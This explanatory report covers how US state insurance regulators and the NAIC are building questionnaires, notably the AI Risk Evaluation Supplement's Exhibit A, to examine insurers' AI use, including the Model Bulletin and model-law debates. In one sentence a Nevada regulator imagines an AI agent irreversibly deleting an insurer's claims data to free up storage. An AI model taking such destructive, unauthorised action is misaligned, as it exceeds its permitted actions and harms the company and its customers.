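# How US insurance regulators are building tools to examine insurers' use of AI

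## What regulators did in August 2026 and how state insurance supervision works

US state insurance regulators met in Columbus, Ohio, from 11 to 14 August 2026 for the summer meeting of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which they agree on common standards. They discussed two projects on insurers' use of artificial intelligence (AI) but adopted neither. The first is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of four optional questionnaires that state regulators can use to find out where an insurer uses AI and how it controls that use. The second is a framework for registering the outside vendors that sell data and models to insurers.

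### Three days in Columbus

The Third-Party Data and Models Working Group discussed the vendor framework first, on 12 August. According to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the group had published a draft on 8 July and taken comments until 5 August, and it invited commenters to speak at the meeting. The draft covers only pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the group, said that a drafting team would revise the text, ideally in time for the association's autumn meeting, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

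The Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group discussed the Supplement the next day. Its chair, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner Nathan Houdek, reported on a pilot in which twelve states had been testing the questionnaires since March. Some states used them in examinations they had already planned, and others used them as a separate inquiry. Houdek said that a revised version would go out for public comment in September. The group's only vote was on the minutes of the July meeting. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, spent the rest of the hour presenting on how companies govern AI.

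On the morning of 14 August, two of the NAIC's standing committees discussed AI. The Market Regulation and Consumer Affairs Committee, which deals with insurers' conduct towards their customers, heard an update on the Supplement. The NAIC's *Market Regulation and Consumer Affairs (D) Committee Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes the Supplement as an "interim solution" for use while regulators study longer-term changes to their market and financial procedures. The committee also heard about consumers' use of AI. NAMIC (2026), the trade body of mutual insurers, reported that the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade group, had surveyed its members, and that 86 percent of respondents had noticed more complaints, appeals and other messages written with AI. Only 5 percent kept formal metrics, so the responses are mostly impressions.

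The Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology Committee, which oversees both AI working groups, met next and unanimously adopted their reports. The adoption accepts the groups' accounts of their work but does not approve their drafts. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft then told the committee that insurers should keep a human involved in adverse claim decisions. The committee's chair, Michael Yaworsky of Florida, responded by describing a health insurer whose almost fully automated claims process had produced more accurate results than the usual process with human reviewers. Most people Yaworsky had discussed such cases with still wanted human reviewers.

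In the afternoon the full membership met as the Executive Committee and Plenary. According to the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary Meeting Summary Report* (2026), it adopted amendments to the manual life insurers use to calculate their reserves, changes to capital requirements, a template for a tool to compare title insurance, and guidance on licensing pharmacy benefit managers. The report lists no AI tool among the items adopted, and there is none among the week's ten accomplishments in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Summer National Meeting Highlights Collaboration and Advances Priorities* (2026), a reprint of the NAIC's press release.

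### Why the states regulate insurance

State supervision of insurance is older than most federal regulation of business. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was not an article of interstate commerce, which left regulation to the states. The Court reversed itself in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), which raised the possibility that federal law would displace the state systems. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which declares state regulation of insurance to be in the public interest and protects state insurance laws from federal statutes that do not specifically relate to insurance.

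Some federal laws still apply to insurers. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) lists the federal statutes on health privacy, credit reporting and financial privacy among the rules that affect insurers' AI. But state regulators license insurers, review their rates and examine their books, and an insurer that sells policies nationwide deals with about fifty of these regulators.

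The NAIC helps states coordinate their supervision of insurers. State regulators founded it in 1871, and the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern it. It writes standards, runs shared databases and organises peer reviews. It cannot license or fine insurers, because it is an association of public officials with no governmental authority of its own. The standards its members adopt therefore don't bind insurers until a state puts them into effect.

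### What gives an NAIC document its force

How much a state has to do depends on the kind of document. A model law is a draft statute that has no effect in a state until the legislature passes it, possibly with amendments. The NAIC adopted the Insurance Data Security Model Law in 2017, and states have taken it up slowly and unevenly. In April 2026 Michael Peterson of Virginia told the innovation committee that 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of the model law's section on reporting cyber incidents, and he described the resulting requirements as fragmented. The NAIC is now planning a common portal so that insurers don't have to deal with the differences.

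A model bulletin is a draft letter from a state insurance commissioner to the insurance companies in the state. The commissioner can issue it without the legislature because it only explains how the department interprets existing laws and what it expects of companies under them, so it cannot add to those laws. The NAIC's December 2023 guidance on insurers' use of AI, the Model Bulletin, is one example.

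The three relevant handbooks, the Market Regulation Handbook, the Financial Condition Examiners Handbook and the Financial Analysis Handbook, are written for examiners. An insurer cannot violate a handbook, but is affected by it because it determines what the examiner will want to see. Many state statutes direct financial examiners to follow the NAIC's handbook. Under the NAIC's accreditation programme, regulators also review one another's departments and check whether each state examines its insurers to the common standard. Similarly, state statutes already require life insurers to follow the reserve manual, which the plenary amended in August, as the NAIC revises it. Under such statutes, NAIC revisions apply without further action by the state.

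The Supplement ranks below all of these. Version 5.0 is among the papers for the working group's 31 August meeting, the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The Supplement describes the questionnaires as optional and leaves the three handbooks authoritative. It says the questions about an insurer's AI governance are not meant to create new requirements for the insurer. It also tells regulators to cite their examination authority, or whatever other authority applies, when they send the questions. The insurer's duty to answer comes from the state law that the regulator cites, not from the questionnaire.

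### Three ways to look into an insurer

The Supplement is meant for use in three existing procedures. State statutes that mostly follow an NAIC model law govern the two kinds of examination. Details differ by state, but a typical statute requires the insurer to open its books, records and computer files to the examiners. The commissioner can issue subpoenas and question people under oath, and a company that refuses to cooperate can lose its licence.

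A market conduct examination reviews how an insurer treats consumers in sales, pricing, underwriting and claims. Any state where the insurer sells insurance can open one, and it may cover the whole business or only one part. Examiners usually check samples of policy, claim and complaint files against the state's law. If the insurer used software in denying a claim, an examiner would use this procedure to request the claim file and an explanation of the software's part in the decision.

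A financial examination is a periodic review of an insurer's solvency, reporting and risk controls. The insurer's home state normally leads it, at least once every five years. Examiners can demand accounting records, board minutes and evidence that internal controls work, including controls over computer systems. An AI model that sets claim reserves would interest them even if no customer noticed it, because an error in the reserves misstates what the company owes.

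Financial analysis is the continuing desk review between those examinations. Analysts start with the insurer's required filings, which include quarterly and annual statements and a yearly disclosure about corporate governance. Larger insurers also file a summary of their Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, which gives the company's own view of its risks and capital. Analysts can send follow-up questions, but they work from documents and seldom test anything themselves. They can refer issues they cannot settle to the examiners.

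Regulators can also use these powers without running a full examination. For example, 16 states used their market examination authority to survey health insurers about AI between November 2024 and January 2025, according to an NAIC release (2025).

### From draft to adoption

A document usually starts in a working group of officials from interested states. The group publishes a draft for comment over a set period, a step the NAIC calls exposure, and then discusses the comments in an open meeting. Insurers, vendors and consumer advocates can submit written comments and speak at the meeting, but only regulators vote. After the working group adopts a text, it sends the text to its parent committee. Important items then go to the Executive Committee and Plenary.

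The working group's plan for the Supplement, presented on 31 August, had two comment rounds. Version 5.0 was to be open for comment for 30 days in September and version 6.0 for 14 days in October, with a meeting on the comments after each. Version 7.0 could then come up for adoption at the Fall National Meeting in Dallas in November. The second round would leave trade associations little time to consult their members and write a letter.

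The NAIC's open-meetings policy allows regulators to do some of their work in private, and the vendor group held two regulator-only sessions, on 9 April and 29 June, to discuss its draft before publishing it. Projects can also face new scrutiny at the last stage. The cyber reporting portal passed its working group in March 2026 and the innovation committee on 30 April. But in August, a few weeks after a cybersecurity incident at the NAIC, Yaworsky asked for a security review before the Executive Committee considered the project. The NAIC (2026) also noted in its preview of the summer meeting that a model law, bulletin or white paper could be added to the plenary's agenda at any time before the meeting.

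### Where insurers use AI

Imsirovic defined three kinds of AI for the working group. Predictive AI, such as a pricing model or a program that sorts incoming claims by urgency, uses data to score, rank, classify or flag something. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a long document, and can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps towards a goal and can use tools, look things up and change records in other systems. An agentic system may therefore act on a claim itself, while the other two kinds would only inform the person handling it.

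Predictive models are the oldest of the three in insurance and the most directly involved in setting prices. Generative systems mostly help staff with paperwork. Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries told the working group in July that the uses he had seen were largely tasks like condensing the 10 or 20 notes on a claim into one summary, which the adjuster can check against the originals. Agentic systems are still rare. Imsirovic said most were in early pilots, doing low-stakes jobs such as answering frequent questions, and that operational and regulatory worries were holding companies back.

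The best source of numbers is a series of surveys that groups of states ran through the NAIC, one for each major line of business.

| Line of business | Survey | Report | Insurers responding | Using, planning or exploring AI | GLMs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 2021 | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2023 | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
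| Health | November 2024 to January 2025 | May 2025 | 93 | 84% or 92% | Yes |

The figure for health insurers is uncertain because the sources differ. Cole and colleagues report that 84 percent of health insurers use, plan to use or are exploring AI. The NAIC's May 2025 release gives 84 percent as the share already using it, while the NAIC's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 92 percent for the wider group.

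Comparing the lines with one another is also risky because the surveys defined AI differently, as the last column shows. Generalized linear models (GLMs) are the standard statistical models of insurance pricing, in which a person chooses the structure and a computer then estimates the numbers. The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) notes that the health survey deliberately included GLMs and the car and home surveys did not. Cole and colleagues found that the life survey also counted them, so life insurers had the lowest percentage even under the broader definition. The figures are also getting old. The car survey predates ChatGPT, and none of the headline percentages separates generative or agentic systems from other kinds of AI.

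Among the car insurers surveyed, claims was the most common area for AI, with 80 percent using, planning or exploring it for that purpose, compared with 60 percent of home insurers. For fraud detection, the figures were 58 percent for car, 55 percent for home and 65 percent for health. Cole and colleagues' table is hard to use for life insurers because it shows 128 companies applying AI to marketing, when only 94 used AI at all. Car and home insurers had built most of their pricing and underwriting models themselves, but about half of their marketing models came from outside vendors.

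Insurers' survey answers differ most from what they say in conversation when the subject is underwriting. They typically tell Imsirovic that they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. But in 2023, 62 percent of home insurers told state regulators that they were using AI for underwriting, planning to use it, or exploring it. Some of the gap may exist because executives in 2026 take "AI" to mean chatbots. AM Best has no official process for collecting data on AI governance, and Imsirovic said he had not seen much written documentation from the companies.

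## From AI principles to questions an examiner can ask

The NAIC adopted its first common position on AI, a set of five principles, in August 2020. Under these principles, as reported in PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC officially adopts artificial intelligence principles* (2020), AI should be fair and ethical, and someone should be accountable for its effects. Those who use it should have the knowledge and resources to comply with insurance law. They should also disclose its use responsibly and give people a way to ask about its decisions. AI systems should be secure, safe and robust. The principles draw on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

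The working group that drafted the principles also called on insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group Adopts Principles for AI* (2020). Proxy discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral factor, such as a ZIP code, stands in for a legally protected characteristic, such as race.

Principles this general give an examiner little to check, because any insurer can agree that its AI should be fair. In December 2022 the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group published something far more specific, a ten-page draft of questions about insurers' models and data, including data from outside suppliers. The trade press article *Insurance industry reps leery of NAIC big data, AI questions* (Hilton, 2023) reports that industry and consumer representatives both opposed the draft at a meeting in March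 2023. The Model Bulletin, which the NAIC adopted in December 2023, describes the controls insurers should have and the kinds of information regulators may request, but it contains no questionnaire.

### The laws behind the Model Bulletin

NAIC (2023) lists five model laws as the Bulletin's basis, and each state that issues the text inserts its own version of them.

| Model law | What it governs | How the Bulletin applies it to AI |
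|---|---|---|
| Unfair Trade Practices Act | Unfair or deceptive conduct by insurers | The insurer must comply whatever method it used to reach a decision |
| Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act | Investigation and settlement of claims | The same |
| Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act | Yearly report on how the insurer governs itself | The report covers governance of AI that supports decisions affecting consumers |
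| Property and Casualty Model Rating Law | Rates, which must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | The insurer answers for rates it developed with machine learning |
| Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law | Regulators' reviews of market practices | Regulators may investigate the insurer's use of AI |

Because the Bulletin depends on these laws, it defines its main term, "Adverse Consumer Outcome," narrowly, as a decision that harms a consumer and also violates a standard the insurance department enforces. A lawful refusal to pay a claim doesn't count, however much it hurts the customer. The Bulletin measures the degree of potential harm by its economic severity, which works better for an overcharged driver than for a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses an operation.

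The Bulletin encourages insurers to test for "bias" as well as for unfair discrimination. Trade groups objected to the word "bias" until the Bulletin was adopted, arguing that it is not the legal standard the industry works under, according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023). The NAIC's members kept the word. The objection has some merit, since a model can show a statistical bias that insurance law permits. But the Bulletin only encourages this testing, and an insurer that finds a bias still has to determine whether it is unlawful.

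### What an AIS Program should contain

Under the Bulletin, regulators expect every licensed insurer to write and maintain an AIS Program, a set of controls and processes for using AI responsibly. The program should cover every AI system that makes or supports a regulated decision, from the system's design to its retirement, and senior managers who answer to the board should run it. The insurer can make the program part of its existing risk management and can base it partly on an outside standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

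The controls should be proportionate to the risk, which the insurer assesses for itself. The Bulletin lists five considerations:

- the nature of the decision
- the type and degree of potential harm to consumers
- how far people take part in the final decision
- how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer
- how much the insurer relies on outside data and models

On governance, the insurer should consider who may approve a system, how independent the reviewers are from the developers, and when staff must report a problem to their superiors. It might set up a committee with members from the actuarial, data science, underwriting, claims and legal departments. The risk controls include an inventory of predictive models, records of where data came from, and checks for model drift, which is the decline in a model's performance as current data diverge from the data it was trained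 on. One suggested test compares a model's results on unseen data during development with its results after launch. The insurer should also have a process for telling affected consumers that it uses AI.

The Bulletin covers vendors separately, because an insurer remains responsible for a decision even if it bought the model behind it. The insurer's program should cover how it checks a vendor before buying. Contracts should give the insurer audit rights or audit reports and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The Bulletin calls for these terms only "where appropriate and available", and they often aren't available to a small insurer that buys from a large vendor. In the NAIC surveys that Cole and colleagues reviewed, about 16 percent of home insurers and 12 percent of health insurers said they used outside data or models under contracts that limited what regulators could see.

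### What regulators may already request

The last part of the Bulletin, on examinations, warns insurers that regulators will ask about AI in an investigation or market conduct action, whether or not the company has a written AIS Program. Regulators may request the program, proof that the company adopted it, the related policies and training materials, and a list of any systems the program does not cover. They may also request the inventory of models and systems that could lead to an Adverse Consumer Outcome.

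A regulator looking into a particular model may ask the insurer for more detail, including the sources and history of the data, the thresholds and other controls the insurer used, and the results of validation and drift tests. For a vendor's model, the insurer should also expect to hand over the contract, records of its checks on the vendor and any audits.

In its closing paragraphs, the Bulletin allows insurers to demonstrate compliance by means other than those it describes, and states that it doesn't aim to prescribe particular practices or documents. A company therefore doesn't break a rule just by lacking a model inventory. It still has to show that its decisions comply with the underlying statutes, which is harder if it doesn't know which models it runs.

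### Which states have issued it

As of 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). Alaska was first, in February 2024, and 21 of the 25 jurisdictions adopted it that year. Four followed in 2025, the last being Hawaii in December, and none is listed for the first four months of 2026. Puerto Rico has since issued a ruling letter aligned with the Bulletin, dated 11 June 2026, according to RegEd's *Insurance Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

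The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own insurance-specific rules or guidance. Texas acted in 2020, California in 2022 and Colorado in November 2023, all before the Bulletin existed. New York issued its guidance in July 2024. Another 22 states have neither adopted the Bulletin nor been listed separately, including Florida, whose commissioner chairs the NAIC's innovation committee.

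Even so, the Bulletin spread quickly by the NAIC's standards. By March 2026, a little over two years after it was issued, 25 jurisdictions had adopted it, according to the NAIC (2026). The data security model law, which legislatures must pass, had taken more than eight years to reach 28.

### What the Bulletin left open

Cole and colleagues point out that the Bulletin gives insurers little to measure themselves against. It doesn't recommend how often to test a model, or set a baseline for fairness, accuracy or drift. It mentions notice to consumers but supplies no wording, and it describes no process for telling a customer about an adverse decision made with AI. It also doesn't specify what records, such as error rates, an insurer should keep to show how well a system works. Cole and colleagues suggest more guidance on each point, along with an AI supplement to insurers' annual statements.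 The supplement would give regulators the same information from every company each year, whereas an examination covers only the companies a state selects.

The missing questionnaire is probably the bigger problem for an examiner. The Bulletin lists kinds of information, so two states can ask an insurer for the same thing in different forms and receive answers they cannot compare. It also has no method for choosing which systems to examine first. The five considerations have no weights or thresholds, so one insurer could rate a claims system low risk because an employee approves every decision, while another could rate the same product high risk because the employee rarely has time to disagree.

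### The argument over a model law

One way to fill these gaps was to write a law. In May 2025 the working group asked for comments on this idea through the NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025), which describes the Bulletin as an important first step but "not the last step". A law would have been based on governance, transparency and accountability. The group also asked whether the law should cover all lines of insurance at once, whether it should apply to vendors, and how it should treat small companies. The group received 33 letters and held a hearing on 12 August 2025.

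Supporters of a law wanted it to cover vendors and set the same rules in every state, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). Consumer representatives saw a law as a minimum standard and asked for consumer protection to be added as a fourth pillar. Many others at the hearing thought a law was premature. They argued that regulators should first identify a problem that existing law and the Bulletin don't solve, and that changes in AI would soon make any statute outdated. Several urged the group to work on an examination tool instead.

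Asking for a defined problem before writing a law is reasonable, but regulators can't define one without knowing how insurers use AI. An examination tool would help them find out. Insurers could support the tool without conceding that a law should follow.

The regulators themselves were split when they met on 29 September, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025). Doug Ommen of Iowa agreed that a law was premature, because the Bulletin already set expectations and the tool would show what else was needed. Michael Conway of Colorado wanted to move ahead with a model law or regulation, because other state or federal bodies would step in if the regulators did not. Mary Block of Vermont said her state could already write rules on disclosure to policyholders, but a model law would make this easier. Colton Schulz of North Dakota wanted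 an analysis of what a law could do that the Bulletin could not.

Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania, who then chaired the group, mentioned two smaller options, a law covering only disclosure or one covering only health insurance. The group settled on surveying its own members about transparency. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, supported starting with the survey. He said consumers learn almost nothing about the data insurers use, apart from what the Fair Credit Reporting Act of the 1970s entitles them to. In November he warned that leaving the law off the agenda would delay specific rights, particularly consumers' right to review and correct their own data.

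Humphreys replied that the group had made no decision. Later in the meeting, he said that a trial of the tool could reveal gaps and inform a possible law. Conway was still arguing for a law in August 2026, when S&P Global (2026) reported that the NAIC had not enacted an AI model law.

### The legislators' competing draft

Conway had reason to worry about other bodies. Congress had debated restricting state action on AI earlier in 2025, and Humphreys credited state regulators with helping to persuade it to drop the idea. State legislators had also begun drafting their own text, which the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers who work on insurance, discussed in July 2025. Erik Dilan of New York and Forrest Bennett of Oklahoma sponsored NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which followed two Florida bills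 that had failed that year.

The NCOIL draft is much narrower than the law the NAIC was considering, and much stricter. It applies to claims in all lines of insurance and would forbid insurers to deny or reduce a claim based on AI alone. Only a qualified person could decide to deny a claim. That person would first have to analyse the facts and policy terms independently, check the AI's output for accuracy and review any earlier human decisions on the claim. The insurer would have to keep records of each review and describe its use of AI in its claims manual. The denial notice would have to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision and give the customer a contact for questions.

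The American Medical Association supported the draft, citing health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage with little or no human oversight. Four trade associations, representing life, health, mutual, and property and casualty insurers, opposed it. Their *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025) calls the draft premature and argues that existing law already applies no matter what tool an insurer uses. It also quotes a comment NCOIL made to the NAIC weeks earlier that legislation might struggle to keep up with AI.

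That comment is awkward for NCOIL, but it applies more to a law about AI models than to this one. A rule that a person must decide before an insurer denies a claim doesn't depend on how the software works. It's less clear whether the rule would protect anyone, because a reviewer under time pressure may approve whatever the system recommends.

NCOIL has since joined the defence of state authority. In April 2026 it adopted the *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, which relies on the McCarran-Ferguson Act and was also sponsored by Dilan. The resolution states NCOIL's position but doesn't bind insurers.

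### How the examination tool took shape

The working group had published its first draft of the tool on 7 July 2025, before the hearing on a model law, so it was working on both at once. Pennsylvania was already using versions of the tool in financial examinations and analyses. The group received 20 comment letters on the draft, and in December it spent half a day editing the text on screen with insurers and consumer representatives present.

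Much of that discussion was about how closely the questions had to follow the Bulletin. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted to leave out systems that don't make decisions on their own. Regulators refused, and Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the Bulletin's definition of an AI system covers systems with varying levels of autonomy. The council also argued that questions about an insurer's finances didn't belong in the tool, because the Bulletin deals with consumers. Regulators kept those questions too. Daniel Mathis of Iowa said that financial examiners already look at how a company governs itself, and Matthew Gendron of Rhode Island said that financial risk and harm to consumers can't be separated.

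Insurers won an important limit on the tool's suggested uses. The draft had mentioned reviews of insurance products and policy forms as possible uses. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned that many states don't keep material from rate filings confidential, though they generally do so for examination material. Regulators removed the references, and Ommen agreed that the tool was best suited to examinations.

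The NAIC's work on AI only partly fits the pattern that Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, described to the working group in August 2026. Imsirovic said that much of the earlier work on AI had been based on principles and that newer work was moving towards implementation and examination. But regulators had drafted detailed questions a year before they adopted the Bulletin, and the Bulletin advises insurers to plan their documentation with examiners' requests in mind. The Supplement states that it creates no new requirements.

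The Supplement makes the requests more uniform and more exact. Where the Bulletin mentions inventories and descriptions of models, version 5.0 asks for seven items about each model, including the insurer's own rating of its inherent risk (the risk before any controls). No rule requires an insurer to have such a rating. But the NAIC directs regulators to use the answers in deciding how much further work to do, so an insurer without one may face a longer examination.

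The disclaimer is hardest to reconcile with practice in states that never issued the Bulletin. Florida and Louisiana are both testing the Supplement, but neither is on the NAIC's list of states that have adopted the Bulletin. The first request in Exhibit B, the governance questionnaire, is for the insurer's AIS Program. An examiner in either state could therefore ask for this document even though the state never issued the Bulletin that calls for it.

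## How an AI inquiry begins and how systems are counted

An AI inquiry begins when a regulator chooses an insurer to examine. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* leaves that choice to the three existing handbooks so that examiners don't receive conflicting instructions. A company may therefore get the questions because its five-yearly financial examination is due, even if no one suspects its software. The lawyer J.J. Silverstein reports in *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that regulators in insurers' home states began sending the requests in the pilot.

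Regulators should cite their legal authority to request information and every confidentiality statute that protects the insurer's answers. The NAIC cannot itself promise confidentiality, so the protection depends on the law of the state requesting the information.

Regulators should also limit the questionnaires to the subject of the review. An examiner looking only at claims, for example, could drop the rows on investments and reinsurance. An insurer that has already given the same information to any state's insurance department should tell the regulator, who may accept the earlier answer if it is still current. An insurer that keeps an inventory of its AI systems may offer it in place of Exhibit A.

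Regulators can use Exhibit A to decide whether they need Exhibits B to D. In the NAIC's example, an examiner reviewing claims practices can stop after Exhibit A and return to the Market Regulation Handbook if the answers show that the company's AI falls outside claims practices. According to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes, companies in the pilot often received several parts of the Supplement, but inquiries may be more limited in practice. By 1 June, some pilot states had sent Exhibit A, Exhibit B or both, and at least one had reached Exhibit C, according to NAIC (2026).

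The regulator decides whether the inquiry goes further by judging, without a set score or cut-off, whether the company's use of AI is limited or low in inherent risk. This judgment is based on figures the company supplied, so an insurer that overlooks some of its models will look like a light user of AI. Fred Karlinsky of the law firm Greenberg Traurig told the working group in June that companies may not be able to identify all their models.

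### What Exhibit A counts

Most of Exhibit A is a table with 13 rows, one for each area of an insurer's operations. Several rows cover dealings with customers, such as marketing, premium quotes, underwriting, ratemaking, claims and customer service. Others cover the insurer's finances, such as investments, reserves and reinsurance. One row, which a car insurer would leave empty, is for health insurers' decisions on whether to approve treatment. The last row is for any other practice that could directly affect consumers or materially affect the insurer's finances.

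For each area, the insurer gives the number of AI systems in use and the number it added during a recent period that the regulator sets. It then counts models in six columns. Three cover models with direct consumer impact, divided into generalized linear models, generative or agentic models, and all other AI models. The other three divide models with material financial impact the same way. In a final column, the insurer describes what it uses the AI for.

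The table switches from systems to models because one system can contain several models. Earlier drafts did not distinguish the two as clearly. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool* was meant to count AI models but gave companies a definition of "AI System". Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland told the working group in June that the tool sometimes used the two terms interchangeably. Version 5.0 labels each column as one or the other.

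NAIC staff split the models by type so that regulators could see whether a company uses only one kind of AI, in which case they might ask fewer questions. Sadkin, the actuary, thinks this sorting is unnecessary work for regulators. He argued in July that they should base their level of scrutiny on the level of risk, according to the NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). Imsirovic similarly said in August that an agentic tool that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need less governance than one that pays claims, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026).

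The rows of Exhibit A partly meet this objection because they show where the company uses each model. But the exhibit counts generative and agentic models together in one column, so the totals don't show the large difference in risk between them. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada compared a chatbot that misinforms a customer with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims data to free up storage. Staff can correct the chatbot's mistake, but losing the claims data could put the company out of business.

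### A hypothetical car insurer

Suppose an imaginary car insurer collects $400 million a year in premiums. The regulator asks about systems added in the past 12 months and lets the company choose its own materiality threshold, which it sets at $5 million. The company has four AI systems:

- a pricing system, in use for years, with two GLMs that predict how often a driver will claim and how much each claim will cost
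- a claims system, added eight months ago, with a machine-learning model that estimates repair costs from photos and recommends a payment to the adjuster, for 12,000 claims a year worth $60 million
- a summary tool, added six months ago, with a generative model that condenses the notes on a claim for the adjuster
- a chatbot, added three months ago, with a generative model that answers customers' general questions

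The company might fill in its three rows like this:

| Program area | Systems in use | Systems added | Consumer impact: GLMs | Consumer impact: generative or agentic | Consumer impact: other | Financial impact: GLMs | Financial impact: generative or agentic | Financial impact: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratemaking | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
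| Customer service | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pricing GLMs appear in both sets of columns because they help set what each customer pays and also determine the company's revenue. The claims model also appears in both because it recommends payments to individual customers and $60 million a year depends on it. The model columns therefore add up to six, although there are only three models.

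The two generative models, however, are missing from these columns. The insurer decided that neither could produce a final outcome for a customer or have a material financial effect, so it counted them only as systems. Half of this company's AI systems are generative, but its table shows no generative models, and the regulator would have to notice them in the column on uses. The staff intended the table to show which kinds of AI a company relies on, and this way of counting makes that harder to tell.

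There is also no rule for a model that serves two areas. The company could enter its pricing GLMs under both premium quotes and ratemaking, and each model would then count four times.

### The model inventory

Part Two of Exhibit A asks for a list of the company's models, which would clear up most of this double counting. The regulator chooses the program areas. For each model, the insurer gives:

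- its name
- how the company uses it
- the broader use case it belongs to
- the program area or areas
- its inherent risk level
- its impact on consumers
- its impact on the company's finances

The imaginary insurer's inventory would have five entries if it covered all three areas. It would include the summary tool and the chatbot because the request isn't limited to models with a direct or material impact. The regulator also asks for documents on how the company assesses the risks of its AI and, where relevant, how it calculated materiality. Staff wrote that version 4.0 had only implied several of these requests, and called the inventory the most notable one to become explicit.

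Imsirovic told regulators that an inventory should show which decisions each system affects and how much the system can do on its own. The seven items cover decisions but not autonomy. An insurer might mention autonomy when describing how it uses a model, but the direct question of whether the model automates, augments or supports appears only in Exhibit C, so a regulator who stops after Exhibit A won't ask it.

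A list of models can also miss changes in risk, because a company can keep the same model but give it better tools or wider permissions. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which AI models performed 59 percent better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, without any retraining. Michael David Ruiz of the consultancy Deloitte suggested in June that inventories should record how systems depend on one another, which the seven items also leave out.

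### Setting the materiality threshold

Materiality is a concept from financial examination. The NAIC defines it as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of an insurer's financial position would change. The regulator can set the amount, or accept the company's own if the company explains why it is appropriate. Accepting the company's amount saves the company from recalculating, but two insurers with identical models may then report different model counts.

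Even a fixed threshold leaves room for interpretation, because the NAIC doesn't specify which amount insurers should compare with it. In the hypothetical example, the claims model influences $60 million of payments, far above the $5 million threshold. But if the model overestimated every repair by 5 percent, the company would lose only $3 million. An insurer that compared the size of a possible error with the threshold could therefore leave the claims model out of the financial columns. It would probably still include the pricing GLMs, since a 2 percent error on $400 million of premiums is $8 million.

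A dollar threshold is a poor guide to consumer harm. If the claims model underestimated 300 repairs by $1,000 each, the $300,000 total would be too small to worry a solvency examiner, but it would be a real loss for the 300 drivers. The definition of direct consumer impact sensibly has no minimum amount. The instructions for Exhibit A are less clear because they describe the threshold as a guide to the company's responses in general. A company might wrongly conclude that it can leave out models that affect consumers if the sums are small.

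### Why risk is rated before controls

Regulators want the insurer to rate each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls. A rating that already assumes the controls work would not help an examiner decide which controls to test. The sentence in version 5.0 containing this request is missing its verb, but the staff summary confirms the intention.

If the imaginary insurer rated its claims model low risk because an adjuster approves every payment, the examiner would have little reason to look into it. A high inherent rating would prompt the examiner to ask how the adjusters check the model's work. Inherent ratings would also be easier to compare than ratings under the Model Bulletin, where insurers consider human involvement, among other factors, when they assess risk.

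The definition of inherent risk suits financial examiners better than market conduct examiners. In November 2025 regulators described it as risk before controls (NAIC, 2025). Version 5.0 follows the financial examiners' handbook more closely and defines it as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting" before controls. An insurer may save money by wrongly denying a claim, so a company that reads "economic loss" as its own loss could give the model responsible a low rating. The drafters also removed the definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers" in this version. The inventory still has a question about consumer impact, but it is separate from the risk rating.

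### Automate, augment or support

The NAIC distinguishes three roles an AI system can play in a decision. A system automates a decision when no human intervenes, and augments it by suggesting an answer or advising the person deciding. A system supports a decision when it only provides information, without suggesting a decision or action. The NAIC does not classify support systems as having direct consumer impact.

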